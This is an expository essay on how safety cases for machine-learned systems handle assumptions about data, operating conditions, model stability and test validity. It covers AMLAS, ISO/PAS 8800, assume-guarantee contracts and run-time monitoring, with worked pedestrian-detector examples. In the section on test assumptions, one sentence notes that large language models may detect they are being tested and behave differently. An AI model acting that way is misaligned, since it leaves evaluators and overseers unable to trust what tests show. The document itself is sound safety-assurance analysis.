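# Assumptions in safety cases for learned systems, and how their validity is justified over time

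## What a safety case assumes about a learned system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for reactors, trains, aircraft and medical devices, usually for a regulator or manager who decides whether the system may operate. The practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and has since spread to cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings. More recently, the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added safety cases to their safety frameworks.

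In every such argument, the author takes some statements as true without proving them, such as that the garage will service the brakes or that the test track resembles the road. These are the assumptions of the safety case, and if one is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too, however careful the rest of the reasoning. Safety engineers have worried about assumptions for decades, but assumptions are a greater concern for a learned system, meaning a system with at least one safety-relevant part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its safety case depends on more assumptions, and some of them can become false even if the system itself doesn't change.

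### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases are usually described in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about some object, for instance that a car brakes for pedestrians in its path. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case why passing those particular tests is a reason to believe that the car will brake. Large claims are broken down into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each one directly.

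Real safety cases are long, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from a University of York project of the early 1990s, shows a claim as a rectangle called a goal, a reasoning step as a parallelogram called a strategy, and a reference to evidence as a circle called a solution. An assumption is an oval with the letter A at its corner. The reference text, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In its example, the strategy is to argue that engineers have eliminated all the hazards, and the assumption beside it is "All credible hazards have been identified". If the team overlooked a hazard, eliminating everything on the list does not make the system safe, and nothing further down the diagram will reveal the omission.

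An assumption in GSN applies to the whole argument beneath the goal or strategy it is attached to, whereas a justification (an oval marked J) applies only to the one element. The core notation also doesn't allow a supporting arrow out of an assumption, so an author who wants to put evidence under one has to redraw it as a goal. An assumption therefore marks where the author chose to stop giving support. The notation doesn't show whether that choice was reasonable, and SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

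Claims also come with a context, the stated scope within which the author asserts them. For automated vehicles, the main context is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, times of day and traffic in which designers meant the system to work. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a deliberately simple example, in which the system operates only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. A claim made in that context does not apply to driving on a country lane.

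The same example shows how easy it is to confuse context with assumption. In the English version of the domain, the law prohibits pedestrians. In the mathematical version, a few paragraphs later, the variable "presence of pedestrian" is false. The prohibition is context, because it limits what the claim is about. But setting the variable to false assumes that nobody walks on a motorway despite the law, which is a shaky assumption because drivers whose cars break down often do.

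Writing down assumptions is ordinary practice outside AI. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, ties the strength of a safety claim to the "realism and credibility" of its underlying assumptions. It recommends keeping them in a separate list and having people with direct knowledge of the subject agree the list well before the full report is due. In this approach, many assumptions are placeholders that a project relies on until trial results replace them. This works less well for a learned component, because its trial results can't be interpreted without further assumptions.

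### Why a learned component needs more assumptions

A programmer writes a brake controller from a written requirement, and a reviewer can compare the code with that requirement line by line. Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for a pedestrian detector. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules only partly capture such human categories, so developers supply a large set of example images to cover the rest. Each image has a label, which is the correct answer for that image, and developers score the model's output against it.

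The examples then serve as a requirement, but a poor one. They cover only the cases in the training set, whereas a sentence such as "brake for any person in the lane" covers an unlimited number. Salay and Czarnecki add that nothing guarantees the training cases are representative of what the component will encounter. This is a problem for certification because ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, assumes that engineers have specified each component completely and can verify every refinement against the previous step. When a training set replaces the specification, they can't verify every step this way.

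Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. When the code is readable but there is no specification, about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods still apply. When there is a specification but nobody can read the implementation, as with a neural network, only about a quarter of the verification methods still apply, but almost all of the testing methods do. A neural pedestrian detector has both problems. These scores measure how much of the usual toolkit is lost, not how much more dangerous the car is, but they show why so much of the argument for a learned component rests on tests.

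*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that developers can state the high-level requirements for a learned component completely and trace them to hazards. They can also specify in detail what data they need. The gap is at a lower level, between the data and what the trained model does.

Tests help to fill the gap, but a test result carries over only to inputs like those in the test. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) observe in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that software, learned or otherwise, gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state. A detector that misses a particular image will miss it every time. Chance enters only through which images the detector receives, so its failure rate depends on the mix of inputs as well as the model. If the mix changes, the rate changes, even though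 the detector's output for each image stays the same.

Kläs and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. They require 99.99% confidence that the probability of it missing a sign without giving a warning is at most 0.002. On a test set of 100,000 images with stop signs, the component must therefore have fewer than 149 such misses, rather than the 200 that a rate of 0.002 alone would suggest. The calculation assumes that the labels are perfect, that the images are a representative sample of German stop signs, and that the car never leaves the scope of the test. They later relax the last assumption, since a car may cross into France and Germany may redesign its signs.

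Outside the scope there are no test results, and no finite test could represent everything that lies there, so they suppose the worst: the component fails every time. Let *p* be the failure rate inside the scope and *q* the share of use outside it. The overall failure probability is then at most

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*

If *q* is 0.0005, the test has to show a failure rate of about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. In the example, *q* grows as signs change and cars move to other places, so a test result that was good enough one year may not be a few years later. Once *q* reaches 0.002, it uses up the whole allowance, and no test result would be good enough. Kläs and colleagues expect that *q* will usually have to come in part from expert estimates, which can make a vague assumption look precise.

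### Four families of assumption

The assumptions that matter for learned systems fall into four overlapping groups, and a single mishap can involve more than one.

The first group of assumptions concerns data. An example is *The night images in the test set are representative of the night scenes the car will meet, and their labels are correct.* Either part can be false without the test results showing it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that poor labels can make a model look better or worse than it is. If an annotator and the detector both overlook the same pedestrian in the dark, the evaluation records no miss. They also describe leakage, where nearly identical frames from one video end up in both the training set and the test set, so the model is tested on scenes it has already seen.

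Safety cases also make assumptions about operating conditions, such as that at most 10% of driving takes place at night. These assumptions fail through distribution shift, a change between testing and use in the mix of inputs or in how inputs relate to the correct answers. More night driving changes the mix. The relation changes when, for example, a hospital adopts a better treatment. Patients with the same readings as before now survive more often, so a model that predicts deaths from those readings predicts too many. Abrecht and colleagues list slow causes of shift, such as ageing sensors, and sudden ones, such as the arrival of electric scooters, whose riders a detector trained on older images would generally class as pedestrians. A shift can occur within the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions the designers allow for. Night driving may well be in that set, but the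 failure rate still depends on how often each condition occurs.

A safety case also assumes that the model is stable, meaning that *the model in the car is the one that went through the tests*. This is obvious for a classical system, since the owner freezes the design at certification and repeats the work when the design changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on large language models which another company maintains and may update without notice, so the owner of the application cannot promise that anything is frozen. Changes around the model also matter. A new camera, or a camera mounted a little higher, changes the model's input even though its parameters stay the same. Abrecht and colleagues, whose four categories of concern are otherwise close to these families, exclude major changes of this sort by treating the system as fixed.

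The last family of assumptions is that the tests measure what happens in use, for example that *a detector that passes in the simulator finds pedestrians early enough on the road*. A test can measure the wrong thing even when its data are excellent and the model has not changed. Abrecht and colleagues object to average scores for this reason, because the usual metrics give a distant pedestrian the same weight as one directly in front of the car. General-purpose models, such as large language models that people use for many tasks their developer never listed, may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

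*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case, shows how such assumptions arise in practice. It documents the learned part of an emergency braking system for pedestrians, with 34 artefacts of argument and evidence. The developers kept the task small. The system only brakes, is intended for rural country roads, and runs in a simulator, with a warning never to use it in a real vehicle. It also checks for camera inputs unlike anything in the training data. The design still assumes that the car has other driver-assistance systems, including one that detects large animals. The developers count braking for an animal as an error, which they call "braking for ghosts". In a car without the animal detector, the component could meet its own requirements and still let the car run into a horse, and testing it on pedestrians would not reveal the problem.

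### False at release and false later

An assumption in a safety case may be wrong when the system enters service, or it may become wrong later. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) draw this distinction in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, using an object detector as an example. Its safety case includes the claim that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the vehicle on the road. That may be true of the first cars sold, but if the manufacturer later changes the vehicle, the old test results may no longer apply, even though they were reported correctly.

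More careful work before release could in principle catch an assumption that was false from the start, but catching one that becomes false later requires continued checking. Under the British military guidance, ASEMS, people should challenge the evidence and arguments throughout the life of the system "in an attempt to refute them". The York method behind the braking example, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), likewise requires the argument to address assumptions from development that may become invalid in operation. Practice with the most capable AI models falls short of this guidance. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for these models focus mostly on the moment of deployment and give little attention to what comes before or after.

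The wording of an assumption can obscure whether it became false or was never true. "Night driving makes up 10% of use" may be true at release and false by winter, whereas "Night driving will stay at 10% for the life of the fleet" was never true if night driving was always going to increase in winter. A sensible author puts a date or a period on each assumption, because otherwise no one can tell whether it has failed.

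### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. A company makes a pedestrian detector, and its safety case claims that the detector misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians. In tests it misses 0.1% by day and 1% at night. Suppose that pedestrians appear in proportion to driving, so that if a tenth of driving is at night, so are a tenth of the pedestrians. The overall rate is the day rate times the day share plus the night rate times the night share. The tests contain 10% night driving:

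0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

The detector passes. In use, though, 30% of driving turns out to be at night:

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.37%

The claim is now false by a wide margin. The model and the two rates are the same, and the company measured both rates correctly, but the mix of day and night driving has changed. The detector exceeds its limit once the night share passes about 11%, only slightly above the assumed maximum. The safety case depended almost entirely on the statement "at most 10% of driving takes place at night", which would have been easy to leave out.

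Other assumptions can fail even if the night share stays at 10%. The night images may all have come from well-lit streets, and the detector may miss 2% on the real mix of lit and unlit streets. Or the images may have been representative, but a model update that improves something else could raise the daytime miss rate to 0.3%.

| What goes wrong | Night share | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed overall |
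|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the release test) | 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% |
| More night driving | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.37% |
| Unrepresentative night images | 10% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% |
| Model update | 10% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.37% |

The assumption about the tests can also fail. Suppose the test counts a pedestrian as found if the detector picks them out in any frame of the video, but the detector picks out 0.05% of pedestrians only when the car is too close to stop. The measured miss rate would still be 0.19%, but the detector would miss 0.24% of pedestrians or find them too late for the car to stop.

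The poor night images and the lenient scoring were faults from the first day. The update made a true assumption false. The change in night driving could also be a fault from the first day, if the company misjudged its customers, or it could have made a true assumption false, if a taxi firm later bought the cars for its night shift.

Two of the failures in the table produce the same overall figure, 0.37%. An engineer who saw only that figure could not tell which assumption had failed, and so whether to restrict night driving, for example, or withdraw the update. Failures can also compound. If night driving rises to 30% and the true night rate is 2%, the detector misses 0.67% of pedestrians. Those two failures would add 0.18 and 0.10 percentage points to the release figure separately, but they add 0.48 together because the higher miss rate also applies to the extra night driving. A safety case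 that sets a margin for each assumption separately can therefore allow too little for several failing at once.

The company should have required 0.2% in day and night separately instead of averaging them. The detector would then have failed before release with its 1% at night, and the amount of night driving would not have mattered. But testing conditions separately still requires an assumption about the mix within each condition. "Night" is itself an average over lit and unlit streets, dry and wet ones, and the row with the unrepresentative images shows the same mistake within a single category. At some point the developer runs out of categories, or of images to fill them, and has to assume that whatever remains inside each category is mixed as it will be in use.

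The example also favors the company by treating the measured rates as exact. At the confidence level that Kläs and colleagues ask for, a detector tested on 100,000 images must have fewer than 149 misses to show that it meets a target of 0.2%. At a miss rate of 0.19%, this detector would have 190, so it would have failed on the statistics alone, even without the question about night.

### Four views on how to justify them

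There are four main views on how to handle these assumptions. Some hold that developers should settle them before release. Others would monitor them in use and revise the safety case when one fails. A third group relies mainly on the operating record, meaning how much the system has been used and what failures occurred. Sceptics reply that, at least for the most capable general-purpose models, the assumptions cannot yet support a safety case. Much of the disagreement is factual: whether anyone can list the assumptions in advance, whether a failed one can be detected in time to prevent harm, whether evidence still applies when the model changes or is used in a new setting, and whether tests of general-purpose models predict their behaviour in use. Another question is who has to act when an assumption fails.

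## The view that assumptions should be settled before release

The company with the pedestrian detector could have avoided most of its trouble by selling a system that works only in daylight. The share of driving at night would then no longer matter. By day the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians, half of what the safety case allows. On 100,000 daytime images, that is about 100 misses, well below the 149 at which it would fail Kläs and colleagues' test.

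People who want to settle assumptions before release generalise this remedy. They want developers to state the operating conditions narrowly, show that their data cover those conditions, freeze the model, and release the system only inside the limits. The main reason is that an assessor can examine the requirements, data and test results before the car reaches a public road, when a mistake requires only some rework. Any method that learns from use has to expose somebody to risk first. Few people hold the view in a pure form, and its best-known method, developed by researchers at York, includes monitoring in its last stage. But most of the justification happens during development.

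### Contracts for a learned component

Engineers have a precise way to write "safe inside these limits", called an assume-guarantee contract. A component owes its guarantee only while certain assumptions hold. Burton and colleagues proposed such contracts for machine learning in automated driving in 2017, according to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the formula:

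*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) for every input *i*

Here *A*(*i*) means that the input *i* meets the assumptions, for instance by being a daytime image from a working camera. *M*(*i*) is the system's output, and *G* is the guarantee, such as a correct box around any pedestrian within braking distance. For a night image, *A* is false, so the contract doesn't apply.

Nobody can check every possible image, so Burton requires the guarantee to hold for at least an agreed share of the inputs that meet the assumptions, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. For something as complex as driving, nobody knows those weights exactly. Developers therefore estimate the failure rate from a sample, which works only if the sample has the same mix of inputs as actual use.

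Contracts also let engineers work out what a learned component has to achieve. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analyse an autonomous aircraft with its neural network left out. They compute the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the whole system safe, meaning the one that rules out only networks that would make the system unsafe. Developers can then test the network against this assumption. *Pacti* (2023) describes a software tool that uses a similar calculation to derive a specification for a car's object detector from the contracts for the vehicle and its controller.

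These proofs hold only if the network satisfies its contract. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) called such evidence "conditional". According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have used contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane, but they check whether the network conforms only against recorded inputs and outputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) favours contracts that can state probabilities, because a learned component will eventually violate a strict yes-or-no guarantee. Both kinds of contract gather the uncertainty into one claim about the network, and that claim still needs support.

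### AMLAS, stage by stage

The York method, AMLAS, is a procedure for supporting it. It has six stages, and each ends with a template argument in Goal Structuring Notation that developers fill in with their own evidence. The journal version of the method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), uses a detector that must recognise stop signs on British roads as its worked example.

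**Stage 1, scoping,** derives the detector's requirements from how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, how many it will meet, and how far away it must see one to brake comfortably. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The template contains one explicit assumption, that the vehicle's safety team gave the component the right requirements. The original AMLAS guidance leaves the evidence for this assumption to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

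**Stage 2, requirements,** translates these figures into terms that suit a model. The example merges all three into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false signs and poorly placed boxes. The score must hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Developers have to justify the translation, which is easy to get wrong. In the example, the proposed justification is to show that boxes poor enough to fail the score also break the distance limit, but the safety argument depends on the reverse, that a detector which passes the score stays within the limit.

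**Stage 3 (data)** requires the data to have four properties. Developers must argue that their data requirements are sufficient for building a safe model and that the data meet them.

| Property | Meaning | Requirement in the example | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data resemble the operating environment and the vehicle's equipment | Images like those from the car's own camera, showing only UK signs | The camera was different but comparable; the images came from Germany, so developers remove signs that the UK doesn't use |
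| Accuracy | Labels and boxes are right within stated limits | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers had training, and developers checked random samples |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | Equal numbers of every road sign | Developers merged rare wildlife signs into one class and dropped surplus speed signs |
| Completeness | The data cover the listed conditions | Samples of every viable combination of conditions | Heavy rain was too rare, so developers added synthetic images |

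The evidence also introduces new assumptions. Deleting the German-only signs leaves the others on the right-hand side of the road, but British drivers mostly find signs on the left. Showing that the data set is complete is even harder, because the listed conditions allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a near-identical example with about 52,000 images and 43 classes of sign. One image of each class in each combination would require about 74,000. Some combinations never occur, but a developer has to say which, and one image is hardly enough to test a combination.

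**Stage 4, learning,** produces many candidate models. Developers log their choices and pick the passing candidate with the best trade-off between missed and false signs.

**Stage 5, verification,** uses data kept out of model development. These data deliberately over-represent hard cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light. The testers also add artificial haze until the score drops below 0.90, which happens at 0.5 on their scale in the example. If normal fog stays below that level, they can argue that the detector is robust enough. These tests find the detector's limits, but their miss rate does not estimate the miss rate on the road. To estimate that, developers need the kind of representative sample that Kläs and colleagues assume.

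In **stage 6, deployment,** developers first log what the installed model's safety depends on, including the on-board computer, the sensors, the software libraries and the expected mix of inputs. In the example, the car runs a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters less precisely, so the team repeats the tests on the car's own hardware. Developers repeat this stage for every update. The template also includes a claim that the organisation will acceptably manage any violated assumption during operation, which nobody can have observed at release.

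### AMLAS in practice

Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. One team applied it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were particularly hard because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments were unsafe and how the model could contribute to them. Another team applied the full method to a wildfire alert system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes what SMIRK's developers believe is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of York. Their safety case was large even though they kept the operating conditions to a minimum. They also found simulated training images especially limited as negative examples (scenes without pedestrians).

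The early stages can miss hazards, as happened with a system, now in clinical use, that helps to diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, a new hazard emerged in which the system correctly detects cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. This discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis from stage 1.

These cases show that teams other than the inventors can carry out the method, but not that systems built with it fail less often. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds, and how to keep the evidence valid through the system's life. The method was designed for models that learn from labelled examples before release, and large language models are outside its main scope. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn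 by trial and error. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that AMLAS concentrates on assurance during development.

### How much evidence is enough

AMLAS organises the evidence, but a developer still has to decide when there is enough of it. Burton approaches this decision through the causes of failure. Suppose the training images contain few people in wheelchairs, which leaves a weakness in the model. The weakness causes an error only when somebody in a wheelchair crosses the road and the detector misses them. That error leads to a failure only if later checks, such as a comparison with radar, don't catch it.

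Burton's four categories of evidence cover different parts of this chain. The most direct is a measured failure rate from tests of the whole learned system. But a very low target failure rate requires a very precise estimate, and the test sample may not contain the wheelchair. The second category therefore consists of targeted studies of the model's weaknesses. These test, for example, how sensor noise affects the model's performance, or whether its confidence is accurate, meaning that detections with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

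How errors cluster also matters. Suppose a detector misses signs in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a sign in five given consecutive frames is about three in ten million. If the detector instead misses the same 5% of signs in every frame, one sign in twenty goes undetected. Both detectors find signs in 95% of frames, but only the first is reliable enough to use at a junction.

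The third category of evidence covers measures that work during operation, including the share of each type of error they catch. The fourth covers changes to the design, such as better training data, a different type of model or narrower operating conditions. Developers make these changes when the other evidence is insufficient, then measure again.

A single category is usually not enough, and even together they don't prove that the system meets its target. Burton calls the remaining step a "leap of faith" and wants developers to choose evidence that makes it as small as possible. He expects that many applications will need restrictions on what the system does before a convincing argument is possible. On this account, developers arrive at narrow limits through the analysis and may have to tighten any they set at the start. Burton does not address how to show that the contract's assumptions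 are valid and stay valid in operation.

### Deriving the operating conditions from data

Experts usually write the operating conditions early in a project. They can give a range for an aircraft's speed and another for its altitude, but they find it much harder to say which combinations occur, especially when these depend on the weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive the conditions from records of operation instead.

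Each record is a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as speed and altitude. Around each point *i* the method places a smooth bump, α*ᵢ*, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of any new condition *x* combines the bumps from all *N* points:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)), with *n* = *N*

A condition halfway up two bumps, at 0.5 each, scores 0.75. It lies inside the operating conditions if its score reaches a threshold, which developers set using records they held back. They might accept that 10% of genuine future conditions will fall outside, but that figure holds only if those conditions come from the same source as the records. Developers can also mark known bad points, and the method then shrinks nearby bumps until those points are outside.

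Christensen and colleagues tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true operating conditions they knew. With the 10% setting, over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were truly permitted. But it accepted only 59% of the permitted conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records contained no data from large areas of the permitted space. In another test, they left a region out of the data. A simple outer envelope around the remaining points wrongly accepted 55% of the conditions in the gap, while their method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% once they had marked points there as bad.

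An assessor can rerun the calculation and get the same boundary from the same data. The boundary follows gaps in the data that an expert might overlook, and the aircraft can compute its score in flight and warn the crew as it nears the edge. When data are sparse, the method tends to draw the boundary too tightly, which is safer than drawing it too loosely. But Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the region shows where data are dense, which does not mean that operation there is safe. A dangerous manoeuvre that pilots often performed would be inside it. They also have not tested the method when conditions change between development and use.

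### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The car industry has turned much of this approach into a specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. In a guide for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins uses the stop-sign example to set out the specification's main requirements.

Developers must define the component's input space in enough detail to begin the safety work, and refine it as they learn more. In Hawkins's example, the input space includes the scenes the car may meet and technical properties of the images, such as size and resolution. Developers must also plan the data life cycle from collection to maintenance. They have to look for shortcomings in each data set, trace the causes, work out whether the shortcomings could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. *The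 Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that the links between safety requirements and data requirements must run in both directions, so that when either changes, engineers can trace the change to the other. Tests must cover the safety requirements within the stated input space, and each test case needs a pass criterion.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the starting point of ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions with a human as fallback. The assumption in stage 1 of AMLAS leaves the same gap.

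The specification does help with responsibility, the other main attraction of settling assumptions before release. The component's developers must tell the team responsible for the larger system about any safety requirement that the component doesn't fully meet, or meets in only part of the input space. Hawkins suggests that if the sign detector fails in thick fog, the two teams might agree that the system need only operate up to a certain level of fog. The component team is then responsible for performance up to that level, and the vehicle team for keeping the car out of thicker fog. If the car later misses a sign in thicker fog, there is a record of who knew about the limit.

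### Still a prediction about use

The obvious objection is that all this evidence is gathered before the system is used. Developers are predicting that British roads will resemble their edited German images, that fog will stay below the tested level, and that future flights will look like recorded ones. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* lists the "continued validity of the argument over time" among the remaining uncertainties in a safety case. It also cites the economist Sheila Dow's point that a probability is measurable only if the range of possible outcomes is known. That range is not known in open traffic. An inspection before release can show that a team reasoned well from its data, but the roads may still differ from the data.

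Defenders can accept this and reply that they have left less to predict. A daylight-only system needs no forecast of night driving. Strict change control, under which nobody alters the model, hardware or libraries without repeating the relevant checks, removes the need to predict whether the tested system will stay the same. A well-chosen limit can also make the required failure rate less strict. In figures from Kläs and colleagues, a stop-sign component with 0.05% of its use outside the tested scope had to achieve a failure rate of about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. Suppose half of that outside use is driving abroad, and satellite positioning catches 99% of it. The undetected share falls to about 0.025%, and the permitted failure rate rises to about 0.00175.

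This is a good reply for limits the vehicle can check. Satellite positioning shows which country a car is in, and a light sensor shows whether it is dark. But Kläs and colleagues know of no reasonable way to justify a figure for how well more advanced detectors recognise out-of-scope inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. A limit such as "only scenes like those in the training data" is therefore much weaker than "only in Germany". Change control is similarly limited, because it covers what the developer changes but not a new road sign design or a new kind of scooter.

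Narrow limits do not make up for poor evidence within them, either. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, Kläs and colleagues require fewer than 64 recorded misses in 100,000 images instead of fewer than 149, even if the car is driven only in Germany. The aviation method's limits also excluded roughly half of the conditions in which the system was meant to work, and a manufacturer would be under pressure to widen limits like those. The case for settling assumptions early is therefore most convincing for something like a shuttle on a fenced site, where the fence keeps the vehicle within the limits and the owner controls most of the changes.

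## The view that assumptions should be monitored and the case revised

Most learned systems have nothing that keeps them within their operating conditions the way a fence does for a shuttle. People who favour monitoring expect some assumptions to fail in use. They want developers to write down beforehand which observations would show that an assumption has failed, look for those observations for as long as the system runs, and revise the safety case when they find one.

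In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, the safety engineer Koopman (2025) asks whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken. The British defence standard he quotes refers to "a given operating environment", but autonomous vehicles work in changing environments that nobody has fully defined. One of his examples is a crash into an articulated bus.

### Dynamic safety cases

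Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) coined the usual name for this approach, "dynamic safety case", in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Using an example from aviation, they described a safety case that engineers keep working on throughout the system's life. The engineers identify the sources of uncertainty, then analyse operational data and update their confidence in the claims.

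In the traditional view, as Denney, Menzies and Pai explain in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023), an argument that needs an update after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. A company that believes this has a reason not to look for problems, since each one reflects badly on whoever approved the system. In a dynamic safety case, revisions are routine, but engineers may then adjust the argument after every surprise, so that no surprise ever refutes it. Monitoring tests a safety case only if engineers decide what would count against it before the data arrive.

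UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to monitor assumptions with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. How smoothly a car takes corners is an ordinary performance measure unless some safety claim depends on it. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a reading beyond the threshold means the claim is false, but that the claim can also be false when the reading is within the threshold. For example, a detector might have a low overall miss rate and still miss most people in wheelchairs.

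The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of crashes, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, which can warn of a problem before anyone is hurt. Developers cannot rely on lagging indicators alone. They must also record which version of the system each reading came from, and reconsider the indicators whenever they update the software. The standard contains many examples of indicators, but Ratiu and colleagues find that the reasons they would keep a system safe often remain implicit.

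### From an argument to a list of triggers

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive the indicators from the safety case, starting from the finished argument that a self-driving car's object detector meets its safety requirement. They object that engineers usually monitor whatever data are available, or rely on their own judgement about what matters.

For each element of the argument, including its claims, evidence, context and assumptions, engineers ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it. They record each answer as a challenge, which is hypothetical before release. For the claim that the test platform represents the real vehicle, the challenge is that somebody has changed the vehicle since deployment. The engineers then name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge, in this case a report of a change to the vehicle.

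For each item of counter-evidence, the engineers then specify what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger at which it counts as counter-evidence. Five of the nine rows in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's table are, in slightly simplified form:

| Challenge | What to monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector does not meet its requirement in use | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in tests |
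| Operating conditions differ from those predicted | Images from the camera | Light levels, surfaces, colours and so on | Images outside the test distribution |
| Somebody has changed the vehicle | Changes to sensors, processors and other parts | Changes that may affect the software's performance | Notice of a modification |
| Somebody has changed the detection software | Software version | Any change to the software | A version without approval is running |
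| The detection software has problems | Software errors found in operation | Errors in object detection | Notice of an error |

Most of these triggers are simple. A car can report its software version whenever it starts, and a single unapproved version is enough to set off the trigger. The camera trigger is set off when more than six months have passed since the last calibration. The triggers in the first two rows are harder, because somebody has to find out about pedestrians the car didn't notice, and software has to recognise unfamiliar images reliably.

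An assessor can check this list against the argument and ask why a particular claim has no monitor. This is difficult when engineers have chosen the monitors by judgement. But the list contains only challenges that somebody foresaw. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave it to later studies to test how well the resulting monitors work in practice.

### After a trigger

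When a reading reaches its trigger, engineers first assess the impact. They review at least every branch of the safety case that refers to the trigger. If the cars are missing too many pedestrians, the tests may have been unrepresentative, the roads may differ from those predicted, or one subsystem may be performing worse than expected. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only the cars in one region. It may also be that only the trigger is wrong.

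The engineers then have to rebut the counter-evidence or act on it. They might argue that other sensors are finding the pedestrians the camera misses, or that all the misses happened in freak conditions. They record the rebuttal in the argument, next to the challenge. If they have no rebuttal, they restrict the system, for instance by keeping it out of certain environments, lowering its speed or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They state the restriction at the top of the safety case until they have fixed the problem. Collecting the data for this can involve owners, garages and manufacturers in several countries with different legal duties.

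The rebuttals are the weakest part of the procedure. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest that a team might point to the absence of significant incidents, but serious collisions are so rare that a few weeks without one are weak evidence. The claim that the conditions were extremely unusual and won't recur is a new assumption, which should have its own challenge and trigger.

### Testing the 10% trigger

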